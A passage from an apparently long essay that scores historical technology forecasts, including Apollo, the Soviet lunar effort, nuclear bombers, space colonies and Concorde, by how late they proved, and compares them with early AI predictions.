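The Commission also had a reason to believe the orders, because promoting nuclear power was part of its job. Congress abolished it in 1974. *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* (Davis 2019) points out that its successor, ERDA, did not share that focus. Within a year, ERDA cut the low forecasts for 1985 and 2000 by about 30 per cent. This fits the idea that the Commission's interest in promoting nuclear power had inflated the forecasts, but the market was also deteriorating in those months, and the Commission might have cut them too.

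### "Too cheap to meter"

In September 1954, Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a meeting of science writers that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter". He also expected the end of great famines, much longer lives, and effortless travel over the seas, under them and through the air. He said that a serious government body ought not to make predictions, but that he felt free to do so as a private person.

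Strauss didn't name the source of the electricity. In 1980 the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, argued that he had meant fusion and couldn't say so because the American fusion programme was still secret. Thomas Wellock, the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, found nothing in Strauss's papers to support this. Both the speech and the notes his staff prepared for it dealt with fission. A few days after the speech, reporters on a radio programme asked Strauss about commercial power from "atomic piles", then the usual name for fission reactors. Strauss, who died in 1974, repeated the prediction, compared electricity to water, and said that the day might be close and that he hoped to live to see it.

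The president of a Cleveland utility called the idea a myth because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. Even if fuel were free, the power station, wires and staff would still cost money. The trade magazine Electrical World called the idea a delusion, and its editors said utilities would welcome many more metered customers.

If "our children" means 20 to 30 years, the forecast was due between 1974 and 1984, and its lateness ratio is now between 2.4 and 3.6. But it was one official's personal opinion about prices, and his own industry rejected it at once, so it shouldn't be treated as evidence of what nuclear engineers believed in the 1950s.

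### The merchant ship Savannah

President Eisenhower wanted to promote peaceful uses of nuclear energy with something more dramatic than another power station, so he proposed a nuclear-powered civilian ship. The Savannah, which carried passengers and cargo, entered service in 1962 and worked well.

The nuclear-powered Savannah cost more to run than an ordinary freighter. Its crew needed special training, the ship needed its own servicing facilities, and some ports were reluctant to admit it. Oil was cheap, so a shipping company gained little from doing without it. The government retired the Savannah in the early 1970s, just before oil prices rose sharply. West Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union each built one nuclear cargo ship, but no commercial fleet followed. We can't calculate a delivered share without a well-documented forecast of that fleet's size, but the Savannah was plainly a deployment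 failure, as supersonic airliners later were. The same kind of reactor succeeded in submarines because navies, unlike shipping companies, would pay for endurance.

### Nuclear aircraft, trains and cars

The US Army Air Forces began work on a nuclear bomber in 1946, hoping for an aircraft that could stay in the air for days. In 1948, scientists working at MIT estimated that nuclear flight would take about fifteen years and cost at least a billion dollars. When President Kennedy cancelled the programme in March 1961, it had run for fifteen years and cost about a billion dollars, and no aircraft had flown on nuclear power.

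In the early 1950s the Air Force planned to fly a converted B-36 bomber on nuclear power by about 1957. The Defense Department dropped that plan in 1953, and later plans moved the first flight to around 1960 and then to the mid-1960s. If the first plan dates from 1951, its lateness ratio was 1.7 when the programme ended and is at least 12.5 today. The higher figure is a poor measure of the planners' optimism because it mostly counts years in which nobody was trying. This problem affects the ratio for any abandoned technology, so the ratio at cancellation is fairer to compare with those for chess or fusion.

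Shielding was the first of two technical problems. About 1.2 centimetres of lead halves the gamma radiation that gets through, so cutting it by a factor of a million takes about 24 centimetres. A reactor with a hundredth of the power gives off a hundredth of the radiation, but it still needs about 16 centimetres of lead to reach the same level outside the shield. Shielding therefore can't shrink in proportion to the reactor's power, and an aircraft, unlike a ship, can't carry hundreds of tons of it.

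The designers tried to save weight by putting part of the shielding around the reactor and the rest around the crew. That left dangerous levels of radiation around the aircraft, and the air scattered some of it back towards the cockpit. To test the arrangement, a modified B-36 made 47 flights with a working reactor on board between 1955 and 1957, but conventional engines powered the aircraft.

Temperature was the second problem. In a normal jet engine the fuel burns in the air, so the air can be hotter than the metal around it. A reactor has to heat the air through solid surfaces, which must be hotter than the air without melting, corroding or leaking radioactive material into the exhaust. The water in a submarine reactor stays at around 300 degrees Celsius, but a competitive jet engine needed air several hundred degrees hotter. General Electric ran a jet engine on reactor heat in Idaho in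 1956, but on the ground, where weight didn't matter.

By 1961 long-range missiles could do the nuclear-powered bomber's job. The bomber's planners had still made a capability error, because they never had a design that was light enough, hot enough and safe enough at once. The early AI forecasts resemble the bomber forecasts more than the power station forecasts. The bomber's planners had a working principle and encouraging tests, but they underestimated what it would take to make everything work together.

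Nuclear trains and cars got no further than designs. In 1954 Lyle Borst, a physicist at the University of Utah, designed a 7,000-horsepower nuclear locomotive that weighed about 360 tons, more than half of it shielding. In 1958 Ford showed a scale model of the Nucleon, a car with a small reactor at the back. A lead shell 16 centimetres thick around a reactor 60 centimetres across would weigh more than three tonnes, not counting the extra shielding needed for neutrons. Shielding weight also rules out Lewyt's nuclear vacuum cleaner. These were exhibits and proposals, so they don't belong in a sample of dated expert forecasts.

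### NERVA and Orion

NERVA, an American rocket engine of the 1960s, heated hydrogen in a reactor and expelled it through a nozzle. Hydrogen molecules are so light that the exhaust leaves at about eight kilometres a second, nearly twice as fast as in the best chemical engines. Shielding is easier in a rocket than in an aircraft because the crew sits far from the reactor, in a single direction, with the fuel tanks between them and it, and because space has no air to scatter the radiation.

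Engineers in Nevada ran one of the NERVA reactors at full power for an hour in 1967 and started a complete engine 28 times in 1969. The government had planned a test flight for the later 1960s but dropped it in 1963, and it cancelled the programme in 1973, when no mission needed the engine. NERVA falls between the Savannah and the nuclear aircraft because its engine worked on the ground but nobody tested it in flight. The planned flight date gets no score because it depended on money that never came.

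Project Orion was far more speculative. From 1958 a team at General Atomic, including the physicist Freeman Dyson, designed a spaceship that would drop atomic bombs behind itself and be pushed forward by the blasts hitting a huge plate with shock absorbers. Their slogan was "Mars by 1965, Saturn by 1970". In 1959 they flew a small model with chemical explosives. A 1963 treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space, which made a real test illegal, and the project ended in 1965. Taken at face value, the date for Mars has a ratio of at least 9.7. But the team received only about ten million dollars, a tiny part of what the ship would have cost, so its forecast was never tested either.

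## Apollo, a forecast that was met

On 25 May 1961 President Kennedy told Congress that the United States should land a man on the Moon and return him safely "before this decade is out". Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on 20 July 1969 and were back on Earth four days later. This success is an obvious objection to the idea that all forecasters are too optimistic about their own projects.

### What NASA expected before the speech

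NASA, the American space agency, had been more cautious than Kennedy. Wernher von Braun, who later led the development of its Moon rocket, had estimated in 1952 that people would reach the Moon within 25 years. In its first long-range plan, NASA (1959) listed "manned flight to the moon" under the heading "Beyond 1970". NASA presented a ten-year plan to Congress early in 1960 (*NASA's Ten-Year Plan presented to Congress*), but President Eisenhower never approved a landing. Logsdon reports in *Project Apollo* that Eisenhower said he was "not about to hock his jewels" to send men to the Moon, and his last budget contained no money for Apollo.

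George Low, who ran human spaceflight at NASA headquarters, set up a group of four to work out a plan anyway. In February 1961 they reported that a Moon landing would require no invention or breakthrough and would cost about $7 billion. Accounts differ on when they expected the landing. Logsdon gives 1968 to 1971, *Chariots for Apollo* gives 1968 to 1970, and a NASA web page gives 1968 to 1969. Using the midpoint of each range, the lateness ratio is between 0.95 and 1.07.

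The group was right about the date, but NASA used neither of the two methods described in the group's report, which is reprinted in *Project Apollo*. In the first, six or seven medium-sized Saturn rockets could carry up a spacecraft and its fuel in pieces. In the second, a giant rocket called Nova could perhaps carry everything in one launch.

### Seven forecasts of one landing

Kennedy's deadline allowed about 8.6 years and the landing took 8.2, which gives a ratio of 0.95. Other people inside the programme also put dates on the landing:

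| Forecaster | Made | Landing expected | Lateness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's long-range plan | December 1959 | After 1970 | Below 0.9 |
| Low's group | February 1961 | 1968 to 1971 | 0.95 |
| NASA, earliest attempt | April 1961 | 1967 | 1.2 |
| Kennedy | May 1961 | By the end of 1969 | 0.95 |
| John Houbolt, NASA engineer | November 1961 | March 1966 | 1.8 |
| NASA's working schedule | November 1962 | Late 1967 | 1.3 |
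| NASA's internal review | September 1963 | Late 1971 | 0.7 |

NASA's engineers were about as optimistic as other people are about their own work. The agency's working schedule was too short by a third. Houbolt, the main advocate of the method NASA eventually used, sent headquarters a report that forecast a landing in less than five years. The landing took 1.8 times as long as he forecast, slightly worse than the 1.6 times for the psychology students writing their theses.

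Apollo met Kennedy's deadline because the deadline was two years later than NASA's target. In April 1961 the agency told Vice President Johnson that 1967 was possible with an accelerated effort. Two weeks later its head, James Webb, and the defence secretary recommended promising a landing by the end of the decade. If Kennedy had promised 1967, Apollo would have a ratio of about 1.2 and we would remember it as late.

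NASA used up nearly all of that margin. In January 1967 a fire in a spacecraft on the launch pad killed the three astronauts due to fly it the next month, and Apollo did not fly a crew until October 1968.

### The cost

Low's group underestimated cost much more than time. *A Higher-Fidelity Cost Analysis of Project Apollo* (Dreier, 2020) gives NASA's official total as $25.4 billion and its own recount as $25.8 billion, or $28.0 billion with the robotic probes and Gemini flights that prepared for Apollo. Apollo therefore cost about 3.7 times the group's estimate. This ratio somewhat overstates the error, because the total also paid for the five landings after the first. Inflation explains little of the error, since prices in the mid-1960s were less than 10% higher than in 1961.

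Outsiders expected a higher cost. In December 1960, a panel of Eisenhower's science advisers estimated that Apollo and a landing would cost $34 to $46 billion, which was too high. Once the programme was under way, the stated price was $20 billion, according to Time, though some experts thought it might cost $40 billion. The final total was about 1.3 times the stated price.

### How NASA met the date

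NASA first had to choose how to get astronauts to the Moon and back. In the direct method, a single spacecraft would land with everything it needed for the journey home, including its heat shield. Houbolt wanted to use lunar-orbit rendezvous, which would leave that equipment in orbit around the Moon while a light lander took astronauts to the surface and back.

The saving comes from the rocket equation. A rocket's mass before a manoeuvre, divided by its mass afterwards, is

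e^(v/c)

where v is the change in speed and c is the speed of the exhaust. Going from lunar orbit to the surface and back takes about 3.9 kilometres a second, and the lander's exhaust left at about 3. The result is e^1.3, or about 3.7, so each tonne that makes the round trip needs about 2.7 tonnes of propellant. Leaving the heat shield and the fuel for the trip home in orbit made the whole mission light enough for one Saturn V rocket.

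Relying on a single launch also reduced the risk of failure. If each of the seven launches in Low's refuelling plan had a 90 per cent chance of success, the chance of all seven succeeding would be less than half.

Houbolt bypassed his superiors to argue for the idea in November 1961. Von Braun, whose own team had been working on a different method, accepted it in June 1962 because he thought it offered the best chance of a landing within the decade. Kennedy's science adviser opposed the choice for months, and NASA did not make it final until November.

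By September 1963 the programme was in trouble again. George Mueller, its new head, asked two NASA veterans, John Disher and Adelbert Tischler, to assess the schedule. They put the chance of landing by 1970 at one in ten, according to *Command Modules and Program Changes*, a chapter of NASA's spacecraft history. Logsdon adds that by some accounts Robert Seamans, the agency's general manager, wanted the briefing material destroyed. In spring 1964 a NASA speaker said publicly that recent reviews had found no technical problem big enough to upset the schedule. The statement may have been sincere, because Mueller had changed the plan by then, but the public had not heard about the one-in-ten estimate.

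Mueller's main change was to order that every stage fly live, with a complete spacecraft, on the first launch. This was called all-up testing, and it depended on thorough ground tests. Von Braun's engineers normally flew a rocket's first stage with dummy upper stages, then added one working stage at a time. Mueller's official schedule still put the first crew on the seventh Saturn V, but the third carried a crew around the Moon and the sixth launched Armstrong and Aldrin on the landing mission. Von Braun's staff had been incredulous at the order, but von Braun himself later agreed that without it nobody could have landed as early as 1969.

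NASA also saved time by doing development work in parallel, although this was wasteful. It began building the main spacecraft before choosing a route, then found that the design couldn't dock with a lander. It kept the first version for practice in Earth orbit while engineers designed a second one that could dock. It also bought rockets for step-by-step tests that Mueller then cancelled.

All this was possible because Congress paid for it. NASA's budget peaked at $5.25 billion in fiscal 1965, about 4.4 per cent of federal spending. At the end of that year the agency and its contractors employed about 411,000 people.

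### Why AI was different

The physics of a Moon landing was already known, so engineers could calculate the speed, fuel and thrust they needed. Von Braun could tell Johnson that a landing would take a rocket about ten times as capable as the Soviet Union's current ones. Low's group had serious worries about radiation and long periods of weightlessness, but both turned out manageable on short trips. Simon and Newell had no comparable calculation, because nobody in 1957 knew how much faster a computer had to be to beat the world chess champion, let alone what a machine would need in order to do any work a person can do.

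It was also easy to tell whether a landing had succeeded, but much harder to tell whether a machine could do "any work that a man can do". This clarity can't be the main reason Apollo succeeded, because the test for a world chess champion was almost as clear, and a computer still took four times as long to pass it as Simon had forecast. The clear goal mainly helped NASA manage the work, since it could judge every proposal by whether it made a landing before 1970 more likely.

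NASA could also divide the work. Once it had fixed the weight of each part and how the parts would connect, one company could build the lander while another built the spacecraft that would carry it. AI researchers didn't yet know what the parts of an intelligent machine were, so they couldn't divide their work in the same way.

More money could therefore speed up the landing. Disher and Tischler estimated that an extra $1.8 to $2.9 billion over three years would bring it forward by one to two years and even reduce the total cost. AI budgets were tiny by comparison. In 1963 the Pentagon's research agency began funding MIT's Project MAC, which included Minsky's AI group, and soon paid it about $3 million a year, much of it for work on shared computers. At its peak NASA spent about $3 million every five hours. American agencies spent about $20 million on machine translation in the decade before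 the critical review of 1966, less than a thousandth of the cost of Apollo. Larger budgets would have paid for more researchers, but they could not have given Simon a computer in 1967 as powerful as those of 1997.

Finally, Kennedy's date was a commitment as well as a prediction, and he could influence whether it was met. When the work proved harder than expected, NASA could still meet the date by spending more and attempting less. It planned for the first crew to stay no more than a day on the surface, and Apollo could reach only about a fifth of the Moon. Simon, by contrast, was predicting what other people would do with computers, and nobody had committed to building a chess champion by 1967.

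### The Soviet lunar programme

The Soviet Union had the same physics, the same unmistakable goal and a government deadline. It also had good reason to expect success, having put the first satellite and the first man into orbit. In August 1964 its leaders approved a Moon landing for 1967 or 1968, but no cosmonaut ever reached the Moon. When the leaders stopped the programme in 1974, the lateness ratio was at least 2.2.

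The Soviet programme started three years after Kennedy's speech and had less money than Apollo. That money was split between rival design bureaus, with one working on a landing and another on a flight around the Moon. Sergei Korolev, the chief designer, died in January 1966. His N1 rocket had thirty engines in its first stage, compared with five in the Saturn V's, and the engineers never built a stand to test all thirty together.

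The Soviet engineers also used all-up testing, flying every stage live from the first launch of the N1. All four N1 flights failed during the first stage, between February 1969 and November 1972. The second rocket fell back onto its launch pad and destroyed it less than three weeks before Armstrong's landing. All-up testing saved NASA time because its engineers had already fired complete stages on the ground. The Soviet engineers had not run those tests, so they had to discover their mistakes in flight.

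This comparison suggests that known physics and an official deadline were not enough. It can't show which of the Soviet disadvantages mattered most, because they occurred together.

### What a commitment adds to a prediction

The nuclear bomber is evidence against the idea that a firm commitment makes a forecast come true, although Apollo seems to support it. The bomber project had official dates and a large budget and still failed. Congress wrote dates for fusion into law in 1980, but the fusion program never received the money needed to meet them.

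Artemis, NASA's current attempt to return to the Moon, falls somewhere in between. In *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, Dreier (2026) estimates that Apollo spent about $290 billion in today's money up to the first landing. He expects Artemis to have spent about $105 billion by a landing in 2028, eleven years after the presidential order that began the program.

Governments also tend to commit to projects that already look feasible. In April 1961 Kennedy asked Johnson to find a space project that promised dramatic results and that the United States could win. Von Braun recommended a Moon landing because neither country had a big enough rocket yet, which made the Soviet lead matter less. Low's group had already forecast a landing for around 1970. Kennedy chose the goal partly because experts thought it was achievable, so some of Apollo's success came from the choice of goal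 rather than the commitment that followed.

Kennedy's commitment still probably brought the landing forward. Before that, NASA had only an unapproved plan to land some time after 1970, which Eisenhower had refused to fund. It is impossible to say how much time Kennedy saved, because without him there may have been no landing.

Apollo is also only one case, and it met Kennedy's deadline with five months to spare. A second crew landed that November, so NASA could have met the deadline even if the first attempt had failed, but another accident like the fire would probably have delayed the first landing past the end of the decade.

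The landing also does not prove that Disher and Tischler were wrong to give it one chance in ten, since unlikely things sometimes happen and their estimate assumed the budget and plans of September 1963. Disher had belonged to Low's group in 1961, so he helped produce an accurate forecast of the landing and then, after more than two years of experience, one that was too pessimistic. The later forecast proved too pessimistic partly because Mueller took it seriously and changed the plan.

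## Forecasts for space stations, Mars and space colonies, scored

Apollo landed on the Moon in 1969, eight years before the date Wernher von Braun had forecast in 1952. In the same series of magazine articles, he also forecast a space station, which arrived late, and a Mars landing, which he did not expect until the middle of this century. A bias towards optimism shared by all forecasters would not easily explain why one engineer, working from one set of plans, was too pessimistic about the Moon landing and too optimistic about the space station.

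### Von Braun's magazine articles

Von Braun published the articles between 1952 and 1954 in Collier's, an American magazine that sold over three million copies at its peak. In March 1952 he described a wheel-shaped station, 250 feet across and 1,075 miles above the Earth, that would spin to create artificial gravity. He expected it within 10 or 15 years. In a text reprinted in *Prelude to the Space Age*, the magazine's editors estimated it would take "about 10 years" and $4 billion, provided the government supplied the money and the authority. They also warned that the Soviet Union might build a station first and fire atomic missiles from it, so they were campaigning for funding as well as making a forecast.

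The Soviet Union launched the first space station, Salyut 1, in 1971, which gives a lateness ratio of 1.3 to 1.9. But Salyut was a small cylinder that one crew occupied for about three weeks. The International Space Station, with people on board continuously since November 2000, is much closer to von Braun's idea, and using it instead gives a ratio of 3.2 to 4.8. Nobody has built a large spinning station. Von Braun's cost estimate of $4 billion was also too low. A common estimate for the International Space Station is $150 billion, more than four times his figure after inflation.

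In *Man on the Moon* (October 1952), von Braun wrote that a lunar expedition "could be completed within the next 25 years". The first landing came 17 years later, a ratio of 0.7. However, his planned expedition would have taken 50 people from the space station to the Moon in three ships for a six-week stay. Apollo 11 put two people on the surface for less than a day. A strict scorer would count the forecast as still unfulfilled, with a ratio of at least 3.0.

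The loose reading seems fairer, because the main claim was that people would reach the Moon. Still, von Braun was too pessimistic partly because he was forecasting a much bigger project than NASA carried out. He assumed a station had to come first, and NASA saved years by not building one first.

Von Braun priced the expedition at only half a billion dollars, not counting the station, and about 60 per cent of that was for propellant. For the six months before departure, pairs of cargo rockets would arrive at the station twice a day, each rocket carrying 36 tons. If they kept up that pace throughout, they would make about 720 flights, compared with about 260 orbital launches worldwide in 2024. The budget left $200 million for everything except propellant, so von Braun must have thought that flying a rocket again would cost little more than refuelling it. For a modern Falcon 9, which reuses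 its first stage, propellant is well under 1 per cent of the price of a launch.

Von Braun was far more cautious about Mars. Smithsonian Magazine's *Wernher von Braun's Martian Chronicles* quotes his 1954 article, in which he was sure that people would go but thought it would be "a century or more" before they were ready. His reasons were the physical and mental strain of the flight and the unknown dangers of another planet. Day, in *Forever Mars*, takes the forecast to mean 2054 or later. It can't be overdue before then, but a landing before 2054 would show that he was too pessimistic.

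Some retellings give different dates. Gizmodo's *The Great 1952 Space Program* reports that the Collier's experts expected a lunar expedition by 1964 and a Mars mission soon afterwards. With those dates, the Moon landing would count as late rather than early, with a ratio of 1.4, and the Mars forecast would be one of the worst on record.

### The Astronomer Royal

The best-known sceptic was Richard Woolley, who arrived in London in January 1956 to become Britain's Astronomer Royal. Reporters asked him about interplanetary travel, and according to Time's *Utter Bilge?* he called it "utter bilge" and said he didn't think anybody would ever put up enough money for it. The Spectator columnist Pharos (1956) thought Woolley deserved a medal.

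People often quote Woolley as an expert who thought spaceflight impossible. A letter in Times Higher Education corrects one such story, which got the wording, the year and the astronomer wrong. According to the letter, Woolley knew about the plans to launch small satellites and said a trip to the Moon would cost as much as a major war.

Woolley was about right on the cost. The Korean War had recently cost the United States some $30 billion, and Apollo cost $25.8 billion. Von Braun had estimated $4.5 billion for the station and the lunar expedition together. Woolley wrongly assumed that no government would pay such a sum, and Kennedy asked Congress for it five years later. If we take "interplanetary" literally, though, Woolley hasn't been wrong yet about human travel, since nobody has paid to send people to another planet. His forecast gets no ratio because he said "ever" and gave no date.

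### Mars after the Moon landing

Opinion was divided before Apollo flew about when people would reach Mars. In 1963, Science News reported that people should land there before the end of the century. Some optimists expected a landing by the late 1970s, while others thought a landing in under thirty-odd years was unrealistic.

Apollo's success strengthened the optimists, and von Braun joined them. Vice President Spiro Agnew, who was leading a review of space policy, had asked NASA to prepare a Mars plan within 30 days. Von Braun presented it on 4 August 1969, two weeks after the Moon landing, according to NASA's *Manned Mars Landing* (1969). The plan proposed sending people to Mars in 1981. Fifteen years earlier, von Braun had put the date at 2054 or later.

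Engineers had learned a lot about rockets in those years, but much less about the obstacle von Braun had named in 1954. The longest human spaceflight so far had lasted 14 days, and a trip to Mars and back would take 500 to 600. By then he also ran the NASA centre that had developed the Saturn V rocket, and the centre needed a new project. Success and self-interest would both have made him more optimistic, and the record doesn't show how much each contributed. Apparent success alone had a similar effect on John Cockcroft, who gave his twenty-year fusion forecast when he thought ZETA had worked.

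Agnew's panel, the Space Task Group, reported in September. In NASA's *The Post-Apollo Space Program* (1969), it concluded that NASA had the organisation and technology to land people on Mars within 15 years. It recommended a landing before the end of the century as a goal, without committing the country to a date, and offered the president a choice of programmes:

| Programme | NASA's annual budget | Mars expedition |
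|---|---|---|
| Option I | $8 to 10 billion by 1980 | Mid-1980s |
| Option II | $5.7 billion in 1976, nearly $8 billion in the early 1980s | 1986 |
| Option III | As Option II at first | Decision postponed |
| Minimum | $2 to 3 billion | None |

The group also rejected a faster programme, limited only by technology, as unaffordable. Under Options II and III, a reusable shuttle and a station for 6 to 12 people would be ready in 1977. Crews would later join several station modules into a base for 50 to 100 people. NASA's internal plans that June had been even more ambitious and included a lunar base by 1976, according to SpaceDaily.

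President Nixon chose none of the Mars options and in 1972 approved only the shuttle. NASA received about $3.6 billion in 1976, or $2.3 billion in 1969 prices, which falls within the group's minimum programme. The group had warned that at that level NASA would have to stop flying astronauts after the last Apollo missions. NASA flew no astronauts between July 1975 and April 1981, though it was developing the shuttle.

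The group's dates for Mars get no score under the rule for conditional forecasts, because they depended on funding that never came. Its date for the shuttle is a better test. The group forecast a first flight in 1977, and the shuttle first flew in 1981, a ratio of 1.5. The schedule NASA adopted when Nixon approved the shuttle, with a first flight in 1978, has the same ratio.

### Could people have reached Mars in the 1980s?

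Politics certainly hindered Mars exploration, and its supporters often say that nothing else stood in the way. The Space Task Group observed that public frustration over Soviet successes, an important reason for Apollo, had disappeared. Some people also openly opposed the cost. On the eve of Apollo 11, the civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy led a protest to Cape Canaveral and confronted Thomas Paine, the head of NASA, according to *The Space Shuttle Decision*. Paine was still telling Agnew that a Mars mission "could be the early 1980s", *Humans to Mars* reports, but *Where No Man Has Gone Before* notes that the new administration was in no hurry to settle its space policy.

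The technical case for Mars was fairly good on propulsion. Suppose a ship has to change its speed by 8 kilometres a second to leave Earth orbit, stop at Mars and start back. By the rocket equation, a ship with the best chemical engines, which have an exhaust speed of 4.5 kilometres a second, must start with e^(8/4.5), or about 5.9, times its final mass. With a NERVA nuclear engine, which has an exhaust speed of 8 kilometres a second, the ratio is e, or about 2.7. The government's decision to cancel NERVA in 1973, after successful ground tests, was political, but it removed part of the technical capability for reaching Mars.

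Keeping a crew alive was a harder problem. Nobody spent a year in space until 1988, and the longest single flight to date, by the Russian doctor Valeri Polyakov, lasted 437 days and ended in 1995. On a Mars flight, the equipment that cleaned the air and recycled the water would have had to work for longer than that without any deliveries. More money could have bought better equipment, but it could not have shortened a 500-day test. If the station had opened in 1977, a crew could have finished one such test by 1979, leaving only two years to fix any problems before the earliest departure for Mars.

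Landing was difficult too, because the air on Mars is thick enough to overheat a spacecraft but too thin for parachutes to stop a heavy one. The heaviest vehicle anyone has landed there, the Perseverance rover of 2021, weighs about a tonne. A lander that could also return a crew to orbit would weigh tens of tonnes.

A departure in 1981 therefore looks unrealistic at any budget. A landing later in the 1980s might have been possible with Apollo's level of funding and tolerance for risk, since none of these problems required new physics. But engineers still haven't solved all of them in practice, so calling it "technically possible" is too strong. Politics explains why nobody tried, but we can't tell from that whether an attempt would have succeeded.

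### O'Neill's colonies

After the budget cuts, the Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill made the most ambitious proposal of the period. He argued in *The Colonization of Space* (1974), an article in Physics Today, that thousands of people could soon live in huge rotating cylinders. He gave 1988 as the earliest date for a first colony of 10,000, and 2008 for cylinders that could hold millions.

His reasoning began with gravity. People standing on the inside of a spinning cylinder feel pressed against the wall. To match the Earth's gravity, g, a cylinder of radius r has to turn once every

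2π√(r/g)

seconds. With a radius of 100 metres, that is about 20 seconds. Ordinary metals are strong enough to hold such a cylinder together, and mirrors could bring in sunlight.

The first colony would weigh about 500,000 tonnes, and rockets could never lift that much from the Earth at a bearable price, so O'Neill proposed taking about 98 per cent of it from the Moon. An object has to reach 11.2 kilometres a second to escape the Earth, but only 2.4 to escape the Moon. Energy rises with the square of speed, so launching a tonne of lunar soil takes only about a twentieth of the energy needed to launch a tonne from the Earth. The Moon also has no air, so a long electromagnetic track could throw the soil into space without rocket fuel. Workers in space would catch the soil and use the constant sunlight there to refine it into aluminium, glass and oxygen.

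Rockets would still have to bring about 10,000 tonnes from the Earth, mainly machinery and hydrogen, which is scarce on the Moon. O'Neill put the cost of the whole project at about $30 billion in 1972 prices, roughly what Apollo had cost. In 1975 he proposed that the colonists also build solar power satellites, which would collect sunlight and beam the energy down as microwaves. Electricity sales would repay the investment and finance further colonies.

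Each step depended on the one before it, and the first was cheap launches from Earth. In the early 1970s NASA expected the shuttle to carry cargo to low orbit for about $350 a kilogram. Over the life of the programme, the real cost was more than 25 times that after inflation, partly because the shuttle flew far less often than NASA had forecast. Lifting 10,000 tonnes to low orbit would have cost $3.5 billion in early 1970s dollars at the expected price, and about $500 billion in 2010 dollars at the real one, not counting the cost of moving the cargo any further. Von Braun had also assumed cheap launches in 1952.

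High launch prices were enough to stop the project, but they were probably not its only problem. The Falcon Heavy rocket, which first flew in 2018, has a list price close to what NASA had promised for the shuttle, yet nobody is building a colony. The plan also needed customers for its electricity, and American demand grew much more slowly after 1973, which had already ruined the forecasts for nuclear power. In 1981 the US National Research Council advised the government not to fund power satellites for the next ten years.

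No one knew how to keep thousands of people alive in a sealed space, either. In 1991 eight people moved into Biosphere 2, a closed greenhouse in Arizona. Within sixteen months, the oxygen in its air had fallen from 21 to about 14 per cent, and the managers had to pump more in.

O'Neill had engineers check his work in a 1975 summer study sponsored by NASA. They designed a ring-shaped colony for the same number of people and estimated its cost at about $190 billion, nearly five times his figure adjusted for inflation. His first colony has a ratio of at least 3.7 if we take the date at face value. No government funded it, so the forecast is strictly untested, though his assumption about launch costs was tested and proved wrong.

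### Two more careful studies

NASA's *A Forecast of Space Technology, 1980-2000* (1976) was more sober. Specialists at NASA's centres projected what technology could do in fields such as communications, propulsion and life support, then checked whether the technology for each proposed mission would be ready in time. This separated what was technically possible from who would pay for it, which the Collier's editors and O'Neill had treated as one question. But the specialists were still forecasting their own fields. When their forecasts conflicted, the coordinators of each field chose one, so some of the disagreement is missing from the published figures.

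Brown and Kahn wrote *Long-Term Prospects for Developments in Space* (1977) under contract to NASA while working at the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation. The study tells four long stories about the future from the viewpoint of a historian in 2077. Brown and Kahn considered one of them the most reasonable and used the others as limits for optimism and pessimism. The study isn't independent evidence, because it drew on NASA's forecast and on O'Neill. Brown and Kahn also listed "ammunition for bureaucratic and political action" among the reasons for writing such scenarios.

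Their optimistic scenario places three items between 1976 and 2000, so the latest due date for each is 2000. The first, space tourism, has a ratio of about 1.0, because Dennis Tito, an American businessman, paid for a trip to the International Space Station in 2001. The second is a lunar programme. The United States sent two small robotic probes to the Moon in the 1990s, but if the programme had to include people, the ratio is at least 2.1. The third is a set of space tugs, vehicles for moving cargo between orbits, "in operation or in development". NASA began work on one and cancelled it in 1990, so only the "in development" part of the forecast came true.

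These results are better than O'Neill's, especially for a scenario presented as a limiting case. But one tourist barely counts as an industry, and a scenario isn't a prediction. In an earlier report, Kahn and Brown had also sketched eight futures, ranging from "Bleak" to "Utopian Far-Out". In the "Conservative" one, governments and companies would do little in space for decades except where the economics were clear. That describes the next thirty years rather well, but with eight futures to choose from, one was likely to fit.

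| Forecast | Made | Due | Outcome | Lateness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Braun, space station | 1952 | 1962 to 1967 | 1971 or 2000 | 1.3 to 4.8 |
| Von Braun, people on the Moon | 1952 | 1977 | 1969 | 0.7 |
| Von Braun, people on Mars | 1954 | 2054 or later | Not yet due | No score |
| Optimists in 1963, people on Mars | 1963 | Late 1970s | Open | About 4 or more |
| Space Task Group, shuttle | 1969 | 1977 | 1981 | 1.5 |
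| Space Task Group, people on Mars | 1969 | 1981 to 1986 | Budget not provided | No score |
| O'Neill, first colony | 1974 | 1988 | Never funded | No score |
| Brown and Kahn, space tourists | 1977 | By 2000 | 2001 | 1.0 |

The scores vary much more than those for fusion or early AI. The most accurate forecasts were for funded projects that engineers already roughly knew how to build. The least accurate were for projects that needed both a large new budget and years of experience that nobody had yet. AI researchers in the 1960s also lacked the experience they needed, but they had no equivalent of the flight surgeons who could have told von Braun which tests he still had to run.

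### Present plans

As of late 2026, NASA is aiming for its next crewed Moon landing in 2028, and China for its first by 2030. No government has committed the money for a crewed landing on Mars. In 2010 President Obama said that astronauts could orbit Mars by the mid-2030s. That was about 25 years away, nearly as far off as the cautious experts of 1963 had thought. Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, said in 2017 that he hoped to send the first crews to Mars in 2024. That date has passed, so his forecast is open, with a ratio of at least 1.3.

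## Supersonic airliner forecasts, scored

Britain and France paid for a supersonic airliner, whereas no government paid for a Mars landing. Concorde entered service about six years late and then carried passengers at twice the speed of sound for 27 years, so the forecast of what engineers could build was fairly close. Concorde's makers had expected to sell hundreds, but only 14 ever flew for an airline, which makes the sales forecast among the worst deployment errors of the period.

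### The treaty timetable

On 29 November 1962 the British aviation minister, Julian Amery, told the House of Commons that he had just signed an agreement with France to build the aircraft. He expected it to make its first flight in 1966 and be ready for service by 1970 (Hansard 1962). It would cruise at 2.2 times the speed of sound and cut the Atlantic crossing from seven and a half hours to about three.

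The first prototype flew on 2 March 1969, and passenger service began in January 1976. In whole years, the first flight took 7 years against a forecast of 4, and passenger service took 14 against a forecast of 8, so both lateness ratios are 1.75. If we count in months and give Amery until the end of each forecast year, the ratios fall to about 1.5 and 1.6, close to the figure for the students' theses. Concorde's performance was near the forecast: it cruised at about Mach 2 and crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours.

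The schedule was still too optimistic late in the project. In February 1967 the technology minister, Tony Benn, said that the first prototype would fly in the spring of 1968, according to Hansard (1967). He expected a wait of a little over a year, but it took two years, a ratio of actual to predicted time of about 1.7.

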